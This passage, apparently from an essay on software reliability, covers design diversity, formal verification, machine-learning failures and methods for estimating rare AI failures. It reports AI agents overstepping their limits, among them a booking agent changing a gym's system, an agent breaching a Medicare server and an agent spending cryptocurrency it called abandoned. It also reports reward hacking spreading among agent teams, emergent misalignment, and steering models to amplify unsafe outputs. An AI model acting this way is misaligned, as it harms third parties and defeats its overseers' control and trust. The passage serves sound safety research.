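Ron and colleagues blame many of the shared failures on hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson, who used the same specification, thought it was not to blame for the shared faults they found. An ambiguous passage has more than one reasonable reading, so in some of the "failures" many programs may agree with each other and disagree only with the reference program. Either way, somebody would have to clarify the specification, because writing more versions would not fix the problem.

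Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied programs written by 12 models for 224 short programming problems. Groups of five programs passed every test for 91 per cent of problems, compared with 88 per cent for single programs. That is less than half the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and the gain was less than a third of that expected when all the programs came from the same model. A company that wants variety would therefore do better to use different models, though it would still get only part of the benefit of independence.

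Experiments like these can refute independence but can't establish it for very reliable programs. Suppose the two programs in Butler and Finelli's hypothetical pair each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. That is 1,000 times as often as independence predicts. A tester who ran the pair for 100 years would still have about a 92 per cent chance of seeing no shared failure.

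Some systems make better use of variety by stopping when the versions disagree. A Swedish railway system in the Gothenburg area ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. A passenger is then in danger only if both programs make the same mistake. This works for trains because they can stop safely, which an aircraft in flight can't do.

### A complicated system with a simple backup

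A different arrangement lets engineers multiply two probabilities with better justification. Burns and Littlewood (2010), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, build on earlier work by Littlewood and John Rushby. They pair a complicated main system with a backup so simple that it may contain no relevant faults at all. Engineers measure how often the main system fails, and they estimate the probability that the backup is imperfect. Then

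$$P(\text{both fail}) \le P(\text{main system fails}) \times P(\text{backup is imperfect})$$

The multiplication is sound because the backup is either perfect or not, whatever the input, whereas two imperfect programs are each more likely to fail on hard inputs. The formula also makes the worst-case assumption that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does. If the main system fails once in 10,000 demands and the backup has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect, the pair fails at most once in a million demands. Sizewell B had a suitable design, with 100,000 lines of code in its main protection system and a much simpler hard-wired backup.

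The probability of perfection is the weak point because it depends on expert judgement. An expert who misunderstands the reactor may be too optimistic about both systems, and multiplying the two estimates would then understate the overall probability of failure. Burns and Littlewood think this problem is manageable for the missed deadlines they study, because engineers measure one system and analyse the other mathematically.

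### What does a proof prove?

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification, usually with software that checks each step. Unlike a test, which covers one input, a proof can cover every possible input, so its conclusion does not depend on an operational profile. The conclusion still depends on the specification and on assumptions about everything around the program.

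The gym's software gives members who join on 29 February a renewal date that doesn't exist. If the specification requires only that the year go up by one and the day and month stay the same, the faulty program meets it, and a correct proof would show that it does. If the specification also requires a real date, no program can meet it for 29 February, so an attempted proof would fail and reveal the problem before any member encountered it. Much of the value of verification comes from such failed attempts, because they force people to decide what they want the program to do.

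A proof's assumptions usually concern the compiler (which turns a program into machine instructions), the operating system, the hardware and the proof checker. An error in any of them can make the program fail even if the proof's logic is correct. Littlewood adds that if a proof is wrong, it provides no information about how often the program will fail.

In a well-known study, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen and colleagues gave randomly generated C programs to several compilers and compared the results. Over three years, they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. CompCert's developers had proved that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. The faults the researchers found in it were in parts without a proof, or in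 its mathematical description of a processor's instructions. They found none in the proved middle stages, where other compilers had many bugs. After the developers repaired the faults, the researchers found no more mistranslations in about six years of computer time.

This is good evidence that proof works, since the same tool found mistranslations in every ordinary compiler. It also shows where the remaining faults are likely to be. Pedro Fonseca, Kaiyuan Zhang and colleagues looked for them directly in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They examined three research systems that coordinate several computers and had proofs of correctness. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results:

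- Eleven were in the code that connects the proved program to the operating system and the network.
- Three were in the specifications.
- Two were in the tools that check the proofs.

One proof, for example, assumed that the network would never deliver a message twice, but the real network could. The researchers found no errors in the proved protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, although mistakes are notoriously easy to make there. They concluded that developers should test the boundaries of a proof with particular care, and they built a tool that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

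The main obstacle to proving more has long been the labour involved. Verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, took Australian researchers roughly 20 person-years, ending in 2009. AI is now quickly reducing that labour. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc, Theodore Ehrenborg and colleagues gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in the language Dafny, where automatic tools fill in much of the proof, but on only 27 per cent in Lean, where the writer has to supply more of it. Models have since become far better at computer-checked proof, as the Navier–Stokes result shows.

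In early 2026, Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, had Anthropic's model Claude write a Lean version of zlib, a widely used library for compressing data. The accompanying proof showed that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. Kiran Gopinathan, a programming-languages researcher, then had an AI agent attack the program with more than 100 million test inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the proved code, but found two faults elsewhere. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program depends on. The other was in the library's code for reading archive files, which had no proof. That code didn't check the size written in a file before trying to reserve that much memory, so a tiny file could crash the program.

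The pattern is the same as in 2011 and 2017, even though an AI model wrote both the program and the proof. Proofs that take little work to produce should let developers verify more of the software, including file readers and eventually the runtime. They also make it more important for people to read the specification, because a model asked for a proof might prove a rule that is too easy to satisfy. For example, a program that leaves its data unchanged would satisfy the rule that decompression must undo compression.

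### What each method can claim

For example, a dam's gate controls must open the gates whenever the water rises too high, perhaps twice a year. If the controls pass 46,000 realistic simulated floods, engineers can claim with 99 per cent confidence that the controls fail less than once in 10,000 floods, or once in 5,000 years. Adding a second program from another team would probably lower that rate, but nobody could tell by how much without testing the two together. Using a simple float switch as the backup, with a one in 100 chance of containing a design fault, would allow a claim of one failure in 500,000 years. A proof could establish that the program orders the gates to open for every sensor reading above the limit, but it would not provide a failure rate because it would not show whether the readings are right.

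If ice can jam both the sensor and the float, all of these claims may be true and the dam can still flood the town. The smaller the claimed probability of failure, the more its accuracy depends on whether the engineers have overlooked something like the ice.

Littlewood distinguishes between achieving high reliability and showing it in advance. Some airliners have turned out to be about as safe as their makers claimed, so engineers can evidently build systems whose reliability they could not have demonstrated beforehand. Even in service, a fleet of 10,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need a century without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate of no more than one failure per billion hours. People can gather this evidence only by using the system before they know how reliable it is. That may be acceptable when each failure is limited in scale, but it is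 a poor way to learn about a system whose first failure could kill millions.

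## What is different about software that learns from data?

Testing a program and proving it correct both depend on knowing what it is supposed to do. For software that learns from data, the most complete description of that is often a large set of examples.

Suppose a gym wants to predict which members are about to cancel. A programmer could write a rule, such as flagging anyone who hasn't visited for a month. The gym could also use *machine learning*, in which a training program works out the rule from old records. A very simple model might give each member a score:

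$$\text{score} = a \times \text{visits last month} + b \times \text{months as a member} + c$$

The training program adjusts $a$, $b$ and $c$ until the scores match past cancellations as closely as possible.

In August the model flags hundreds of students who have gone home for the summer and will be back. No line of code mentions students, so there is no line to correct. The gym can add more student records and fit the numbers again, and the new fit will probably put less weight on missed visits. That helps with the students, but the same three numbers set every member's score, so the model may now miss an accountant who has stopped coming.

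A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, has billions of such numbers. Its developers first fit these numbers so that the model predicts the next word in a huge collection of text. They then adjust the numbers using examples of good answers and ratings from people or other programs. These examples and ratings serve as the specification, but they cover only a tiny part of what users will ask.

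Software that learns from data differs from ordinary software partly in degree. Fixing one fault in ordinary code can also cause another, and a gym can put ordinary code around its model to limit the damage from the model's errors. But a programmer who finds a wrong line of code can usually work out what else depends on it, and nobody can yet do that reliably for the numbers in a model that has billions of them.

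Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on Monday and a wrong one on Tuesday. In the formula for failure probability, $O(x)$ was always 0 or 1. For these models a probability $q(x)$ takes its place:

$$p = \sum_{x} P_{op}(x)\,q(x)$$

One right answer to $x$ tells a tester only that $q(x)$ is less than 1.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

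Developers usually hold back part of their data and test the finished model on it. This catches a model that has only memorised its examples. But the held-back data comes from the same source as the rest, so the test reveals little about *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use.

One model for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on ink marks in the photographs. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous, so the marks were a good sign of cancer. A model like that can score well on similar photographs and still be of little use to a doctor who hasn't made a diagnosis yet.

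D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite that case but concentrate on a different problem, *underspecification*, in which the data and the test don't determine which of several rules the model learns. Suppose a packing firm trains a camera to separate apples from pears, and in its photographs every apple is red and every pear is green. "Red means apple" and "round means apple" both sort the photographs perfectly. The model may learn either rule, depending on the random numbers its training started from. No test on similar photographs can reveal which rule it learned, so the firm will find out when its first green apples arrive.

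D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting point. On ordinary photographs the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated photographs the average was about 20 per cent and the standard deviation 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones. The performance of ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

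Those models are old and small by today's standards, and size seems to help. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger language models with different starting points grew more alike late in training, while smaller ones never did. The models agreed less on rare words than on common ones, which is discouraging if the concern is rare inputs. Later updates can also make models that used to behave alike diverge. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites versions of a model that refused requests alike but differed after identical further training.

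### Right once or right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The team wrote 136 questions and three close variants of each, and put every version to each of 18 models six times. Researchers call one complete run of a model on a task a *rollout*.

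The five best models were correct in 96 to 98 per cent of single rollouts. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would be correct in all 16 rollouts, four on each of the four versions. The same five models averaged 86 per cent on this measure, and the best reached 92 per cent.

If every answer had an independent 97 per cent chance of being right, 16 in a row would be right only about 61 per cent of the time ($0.97^{16}$). The real figure is higher because the errors cluster. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six rollouts. These are like ordinary bugs, because anyone who tries the question will see the failure. The other half came from questions that the model got right some of the time, and a tester who asks once can easily miss these failures.

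Testing similar questions didn't help much either. When one of the 12 best models failed in a set of four versions, it usually failed on just one and got the other three right every time. But different models often failed on the same version, and in one set 15 of the 18 did. A company that uses one model to check another therefore gets less protection than their separate error rates suggest, as happened with separately written programs.

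In about 8 per cent of the wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. For example, it might give the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had changed. This kind of distribution shift persists even in models trained on enormous amounts of text.

These percentages don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already got wrong. People working with pen and paper got 91 per cent of the original questions right, which is below the best models' score on a single try, but nobody asked them to answer the questions 16 times.

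A model can also be consistently wrong. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), researchers gave coding models vague descriptions of programming tasks and asked for ten programs for each. On one set of tasks, all ten programs behaved indistinguishably for between 50 and 73 per cent of the descriptions. Users who took this agreement as a sign that their descriptions were clear would have been mistaken.

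### Narrow training with broad effects

When the gym refitted its model, the accountant's score changed because of the students. Language models can show a stranger version of this. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model on thousands of coding answers that contained security holes without mentioning them. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for the same sort of code for a security class, so the code alone can't have caused it.

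Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, where "misalignment" means behaviour at odds with what the developers intended. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training an open model with 70 billion fitted numbers on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to about 41 per cent.

It is also far from universal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that only two of 12 open models showed it consistently, and that it was worse in larger models. Both had over 200 billion fitted numbers, but the financial result came from a much smaller model, so any size threshold must depend on the data or on how researchers measure the effect. The effect is also hard to measure. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the standard measure gives substantially different results when a different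 judge scores the same answers, and it doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

Nobody has established why the effects of narrow training spread like this. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards. This would make sense if the training strengthens tendencies the model already had.

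In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, stopping the narrow training early prevented the problem in most cases, and the models kept over 90 per cent of their performance on the task. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that in one model early stopping only suppressed the behaviour. It also describes three remedies that reduced the bad behaviour, though some of it still appeared in particular contexts, including harmless ones. Such a model can pass the usual tests and still have a fault that appears only in certain contexts, and its developers may not know which ones.

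### Erratic errors and consistent ones

A bathroom scale that always reads 2 kg too high has a consistent error. One that reads 2 kg too high half the time and 2 kg too low the other half is right on average but erratic. Both have the same average squared error, and statisticians separate the two cases with the formula

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

For the first scale the whole error of 4 is squared bias, and for the second it is all variance.

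In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) applied this to language models. They asked whether capable models will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal, which would appear as bias, or by doing things that serve no goal, which would appear as variance. They tested models on science, general knowledge, programming and attitudes to safety, usually taking at least 30 answers to each question.

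The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because longer attempts at the same question were also more erratic than shorter ones and about equally accurate. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were no more consistent and perhaps less, though that trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, but averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

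Hägele and colleagues expect AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than to steadily pursue a bad goal. They tested models from 2025 on tasks with clear right answers. They warn that bias could dominate where developers train a model towards a badly chosen target.

Their measure also works poorly for rare failures. If an agent deliberately sabotages one rollout in a hundred, and each rollout scores 1 for good behaviour and 0 for bad, the agent's average score is 0.99. Its squared bias is $0.01^2 = 0.0001$ and its variance is $0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099$. Variance makes up 99 per cent of the error, even though every failure was deliberate. When failures are rare, then, a high share of variance is almost no evidence about whether a goal caused them.

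### When agents act on real systems

An *AI agent* is a model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running programs or using websites. Australia's cyber-security agency, ASD (2026), described an agent that was supposed to book gym classes. It changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo this. The leap-day bug makes a gym's membership program stop, whereas an agent can keep going and do things nobody thought to forbid.

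A more serious case began on 19 June 2026, when an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian government body, then turned to a website for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a weakness that let it run instructions on the server without a password, and it retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The company documented the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of runs, and told the Australian agency responsible on 10 September, almost 12 weeks after the event.

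By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour, most of them from May or June. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that in some of these cases the model's written reasoning included doubts about whether it had permission, but the model went ahead anyway. In one case, the model used someone else's cryptocurrency after its reasoning described the funds as "effectively abandoned".

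It matters whether these failures were accidents or the pursuit of a goal that nobody intended. If a mistaken belief caused an agent's failure, correcting the belief should prevent a repeat, but an agent with an unintended goal will tend to look for another way to reach it when people block the first one.

During a security exercise, Anthropic's model Claude was told that it had no internet access. By Anthropic's account, Claude therefore mistook the real systems it found for part of the exercise. In Leveson's terms, this would be an accident in which the controller had a false model of what it was controlling. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* compares the incident to OpenAI's, because Claude carried on after noting in its reasoning that there was a problem.

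Ignorance is also a poor explanation for the OpenAI cases in which the model questioned its permission. At least three explanations are left:

- The model pursued the task that people had given it, and nothing in its training effectively limited the means.
- Training had taught it to seek high scores, whatever the task.
- It reasoned its way to a sincere but wrong conclusion that it was allowed to go on.

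All three predict much the same actions. The Medicare agent showed persistence by switching websites, but it was still looking for the information people had asked for. Written reasoning helps only somewhat, since it can leave out what drove a decision. Rerunning the agent from the same point, without the grader or with an explicit ban on entering the server, would be more informative. Investigators can do this only if developers keep detailed records, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends which ones to keep.

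Score-seeking is at least possible. *Greed Is Learned* (Che and Wu, 2026) showed that training with rewards can make a model pursue a displayed score in new settings at the expense of its task. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that OpenAI's automated graders probably rewarded cheating they had failed to detect, which made further cheating more likely. In one published case, the grader did mark some of the offending answers as correct.

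Clear examples of agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals are still hard to establish. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) offered rewards for reproducible cases and gave awards to nine of 295 submissions.

### How cheating spreads among agents

Developers increasingly run agents in teams that share their work, so one agent's misbehaviour can affect the rest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one incorrect test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified.

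Working alone, 7 per cent of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 4 per cent cheated if the record held only honest work, and 94 per cent did once it showed a teammate's cheat marked "accepted". Suppose ten agents each have an independent 7 per cent chance of cheating. The chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.93^{10} \approx 52\%$$

and if an automatic check accepts that one cheat, most of the others may copy it. Tests of single agents would give no hint of this.

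Catching the cheat did not reliably stop agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record copied it. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before the cheat was accepted. With the same warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record had no labels, compared with 82 per cent when it marked the cheat as accepted.

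Vaid also linked agents in networks of 256, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

The record may affect agents by making cheating look permitted, or by showing them code that works. The strong effect of the "accepted" label suggests that permission matters, but agents also copied rejected cheats, which suggests that know-how matters too. The agents' fitted numbers never changed, and much of the effect depended on the shared text. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, it cheated on the next problem 39 per cent of the time, against 32 per cent without that history. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Developers can therefore take steps to reduce the effect, for example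 by accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, used only programming tasks and ran about four-fifths of the agents on one OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. However, Vaid notes another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

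Cheating has also spread without anyone planting an example. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that worked on mathematical proofs and shared a library. The system automatically added every accepted proof to the library, so agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones. Copying may explain less in other cases, such as one in which agents used a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

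### Ordinary faults or a new kind of failure?

One could regard all this as the usual early trouble with a new technology. Reliability on easy questions is improving quickly. On the 16-out-of-16 measure, scores rose from 83 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 92 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to 74 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. Several of the incidents also involved ordinary security failures. The Medicare server had a weakness that a human intruder might have used. OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation.

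The argument for a new kind of failure begins with the Medicare breach, which required skill. A weaker agent would have met the same refusal and given up. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and one lesson OpenAI lists in its technical report on the incident is that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment. Developers can't just train persistence away, because customers want agents that don't stop at the first obstacle. The larger open models were also more prone to emergent misalignment, which supports the same argument, but two affected models out of 12 are thin evidence for a trend.

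These views conflict less than they seem to, because one is mainly about how often a model fails at a given task and the other is about how much harm a failure can do. If the failure rate per task falls tenfold while people give the model a hundred times as many tasks, it will produce ten times as many failures. If the new tasks also give it access to passwords and payment details, the worst failures will be more serious.

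On present evidence, engineering is reducing simple mistakes, and probably some of the cheating. It is much less clear whether engineering is reducing the cases in which an agent recognises a limit and goes past it. The published incidents can't settle this because they lack comparable figures for how much work the agents did and how much access they had. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by a group that evaluates AI systems, relies mostly on what companies chose to publish, and METR can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves. It would favour the first view if agents with the same tasks and access crossed fewer limits in each new generation, and the second if they crossed more as they became better at getting round obstacles.

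## Can the rate of a rare AI failure be estimated before it happens?

Suppose an AI agent does something disastrous in one task out of ten million. If people give it a billion tasks a day, it will fail about a hundred times a day. Yet a developer who runs 3,000 test rollouts before release has a 99.97 per cent chance of seeing no failure. By the rule of three, the developer can conclude from 3,000 clean rollouts only that the failure rate is probably below one in 1,000, which would still allow up to a million failures a day.

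Some published safety tests are too small to rule out rare failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study in which 2,800 rollouts of an OpenAI model showed none of the misbehaviour being tested for. OpenAI's 2024 test for deception in its o1 model used 100,000 prompts, but even finding no deception would not have ruled out a rate of one failure in 33,000.

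If the failure probability is $p$, testers need about $1/p$ rollouts on average to see one failure, and many more for a useful estimate. In $n$ rollouts they expect $np$ failures, and chance makes that count vary by about $\sqrt{np}$. The relative error is therefore about

$$\frac{\sqrt{np}}{np} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

Estimating a failure rate $p$ with an error of 10 per cent requires $np = 100$, or $n = 100/p$ rollouts. A rate of one in ten million requires a billion rollouts, as many as the agent's customers run in a day. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that a rate of one in a billion requires about 100 billion.

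Researchers have found more efficient methods that can estimate the rate of coding mistakes in one small model down to about one in 100,000 from roughly a thousand judged rollouts. They have checked estimates of one-in-a-billion rates only on much simpler events, such as whether a particular word turns up in a story.

Asking each question only once can also hide a failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open models trained to refuse such requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests, but when the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74 per cent of them. For Qwen2.5-7B, the first figure was also 1.6 per cent, but the second was only 64 per cent.

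The automatic judge may have wrongly flagged some of these answers as harmful. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to about 63 per cent of requests, even if the model never failed. This judge's error rate was probably lower, since it flagged answers from a third model, Olmo-3-7B, for only 18 per cent of requests.

### Sampling where the failure is common

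*Importance sampling* is a standard statistical way of estimating the probability of a rare event. Testers sample from an altered process in which the event is common, then correct for the alteration. Let $P(y)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $y$, let $Q(y)$ be the probability that an altered model gives it, and let $f(y)$ be 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

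$$p = \sum_y P(y)\,f(y) = \sum_y Q(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\,f(y)$$

Testers can therefore draw $n$ answers from the altered model and calculate

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(y_i)}{Q(y_i)}\,f(y_i)$$

Each answer's weight is the ratio $P/Q$, so a failing answer that the alteration made 1,000 times as likely counts as a thousandth of a failure.

For example, the chance that 20 tosses of a fair coin all land heads is about one in a million. Estimating it to within 10 per cent by tossing the coin would take about 100 million sets of 20 tosses. A weighted coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time gives 20 heads in about 12 per cent of sets. Each of those sets has a weight of

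$$\left(\frac{0.5}{0.9}\right)^{20} \approx 7.8 \times 10^{-6}$$

In 1,000 sets, about 122 would be all heads, so the estimate would be $122 \times 7.8 \times 10^{-6} / 1{,}000$, or about one in a million. Its relative error would be about 9 per cent.

Now suppose 20 tails should count too. The true probability doubles, but the weighted coin gives 20 tails only once in $10^{20}$ sets, so the estimate stays at about one in a million. Nothing in the 1,000 sets would reveal the mistake. Importance sampling is right on average if the altered process can produce every kind of failure, but a sample of practical size can miss the kinds that the process rarely produces.

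A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so an answer's weight is the product of the ratios between the two models' probabilities for each token. If those probabilities differ by 2 per cent at each of 500 tokens, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 20,000. This is a serious problem for agents, which may write many thousands of tokens during one task.

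### Finding the dangerous prompts

A model's overall failure rate depends on which prompts it receives, $P_{op}(x)$, and on how often it fails on each one, $q(x)$. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure $q(x)$ for a modest number of prompts and use the highest values to predict how bad the worst prompt will be among many more. They found that the highest value among $n$ prompts, $q_n$, roughly follows

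$$-\ln q_n \approx C n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants that they fit to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test.

Suppose the worst of 1,000 prompts has a failure chance $q_n$ of one in 22,000, so that $-\ln q_n$ is 10, and suppose $-\ln q_n$ halves each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For the worst of 100,000 prompts it would be 2.5, a failure chance of about 8 per cent. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably show no failure, but testers could predict from the measured probabilities that wider use was likely to include a much worse prompt.

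Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the failure probability of the worst prompt among 90,000, and 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72 per cent were that close, and about a third were too low. Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one fixed sentence of dangerous instructions, which a computer can calculate without sampling answers. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, the researchers correctly predicted three times out of four whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

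The test prompts and the later prompts came from the same source, so these results do not cover distribution shift, which an attacker would cause by changing a prompt until it works. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can greatly change the risk. They estimated that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes. For the most dangerous of 25 rewordings, the estimate was 19 per cent.

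*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) used importance sampling to search for dangerous inputs. The models always output the most likely next token, so all the randomness was in the input. Wu and Hilton estimated how likely a random string, such as jumbled English words, was to make the model output a particular token next. One of their methods repeatedly changed a token in the string, favouring changes that made the target token more likely, and then weighted the results to correct for this bias.

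They tested this on events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, allowing each estimate about 65,000 runs of the model. To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random strings through each model. Importance sampling did clearly better than direct sampling. Testing this way was feasible because the models had at most four layers and the event was a single token, which a developer could block if it were dangerous.

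### Estimates from inside the model

Importance sampling requires finding some failures before weighting them, which is not always possible. Wu and Hilton give the example of SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a 256-bit number. Finding an input that produces a chosen number is computationally infeasible, but we can easily estimate how often random inputs would produce it by treating the outputs as random.

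The researchers also tried a method that can estimate the rate without finding a failure. They recorded a model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, split each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combined every first part with every second part. With 65,000 records, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may correspond to the rare output. The method beat direct sampling but not importance sampling. It assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

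The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the group where Wu and Hilton did this work, proposes following probabilities through a network layer by layer. In its illustration, a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active one time in 100. If they are independent, the probability is

$$\left(\frac{1}{100}\right)^{20} = 10^{-40}$$

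But suppose one unusual kind of request activates all 20 features and arrives once in a million requests. The true probability is then at least one in a million. A useful method would have to detect such connections between features. The group acknowledges that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies *multilevel splitting* to a model's internal activity. The technique keeps the samples that come closest to the event, replaces the others with altered copies of them, and repeats. If a tenth of the samples pass at each of seven stages, the estimated probability is $0.1^7$, or one in ten million. This avoids some of the heavy computation that importance sampling needs, but the estimate is only as good as the researchers' statistical description of normal internal activity. Which method performed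 best depended on how the researchers measured the amount of computation used.

### Undoing safety training

To use importance sampling on a model's answers, testers need an altered model that fails often but otherwise resembles the original. Angell and colleagues make one by *steering*. They record a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, take the difference between the two averages, and add it to the model's activity while it writes. Adding more of this difference produces more failures but makes the model less like the original. To limit this, they mix in some of the original model's choices and can switch back to the original partway through an answer. Their estimates matched direct counts while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

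Reichherzer and colleagues get the push from safety training itself. In their main example, Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters, has to complete a line of code that compares two secret strings. A safe comparison takes the same time whatever the strings contain, but an ordinary equality test can take longer when more characters match, which helps an attacker guess the secret. The researchers trained the model to write the safe version. Both before and after this training, 2,000 rollouts usually contained no failure, so a test of that size could not show whether the training had helped.

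Their method has three steps, which they call "amplify, locate, estimate". To amplify the failure, they compare the probability of each possible next token $u$ before and after the training, and push the model the opposite way:

$$\ln p_\alpha(u) = \ln p_{\text{before}}(u) + \alpha\left[\ln p_{\text{before}}(u) - \ln p_{\text{after}}(u)\right] - \ln Z_\alpha$$

Here $Z_\alpha$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting $\alpha = -1$ gives the trained model, $\alpha = 0$ gives the model before training, and larger values push the model further from safety. If training cut the odds of an unsafe token relative to a safe one by a factor of 10, raising $\alpha$ by 1 multiplies those odds by 10.

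Next they choose a value of $\alpha$. Failures are too rare to count if it is too low, and the rate levels off if it is too high because nearly every rollout fails. In between, the logarithm of the failure rate often rises roughly linearly with $\alpha$. To find the upper end of this linear range, they generate 128 rollouts at each of several values of $\alpha$ and measure how far the model's output has moved from the original. They convert this distance into a rough failure-rate curve by assuming that most of the movement comes from failures becoming more common, so nobody has to judge any answers at this stage. In the main example, this method gave $\alpha = 4.5$.

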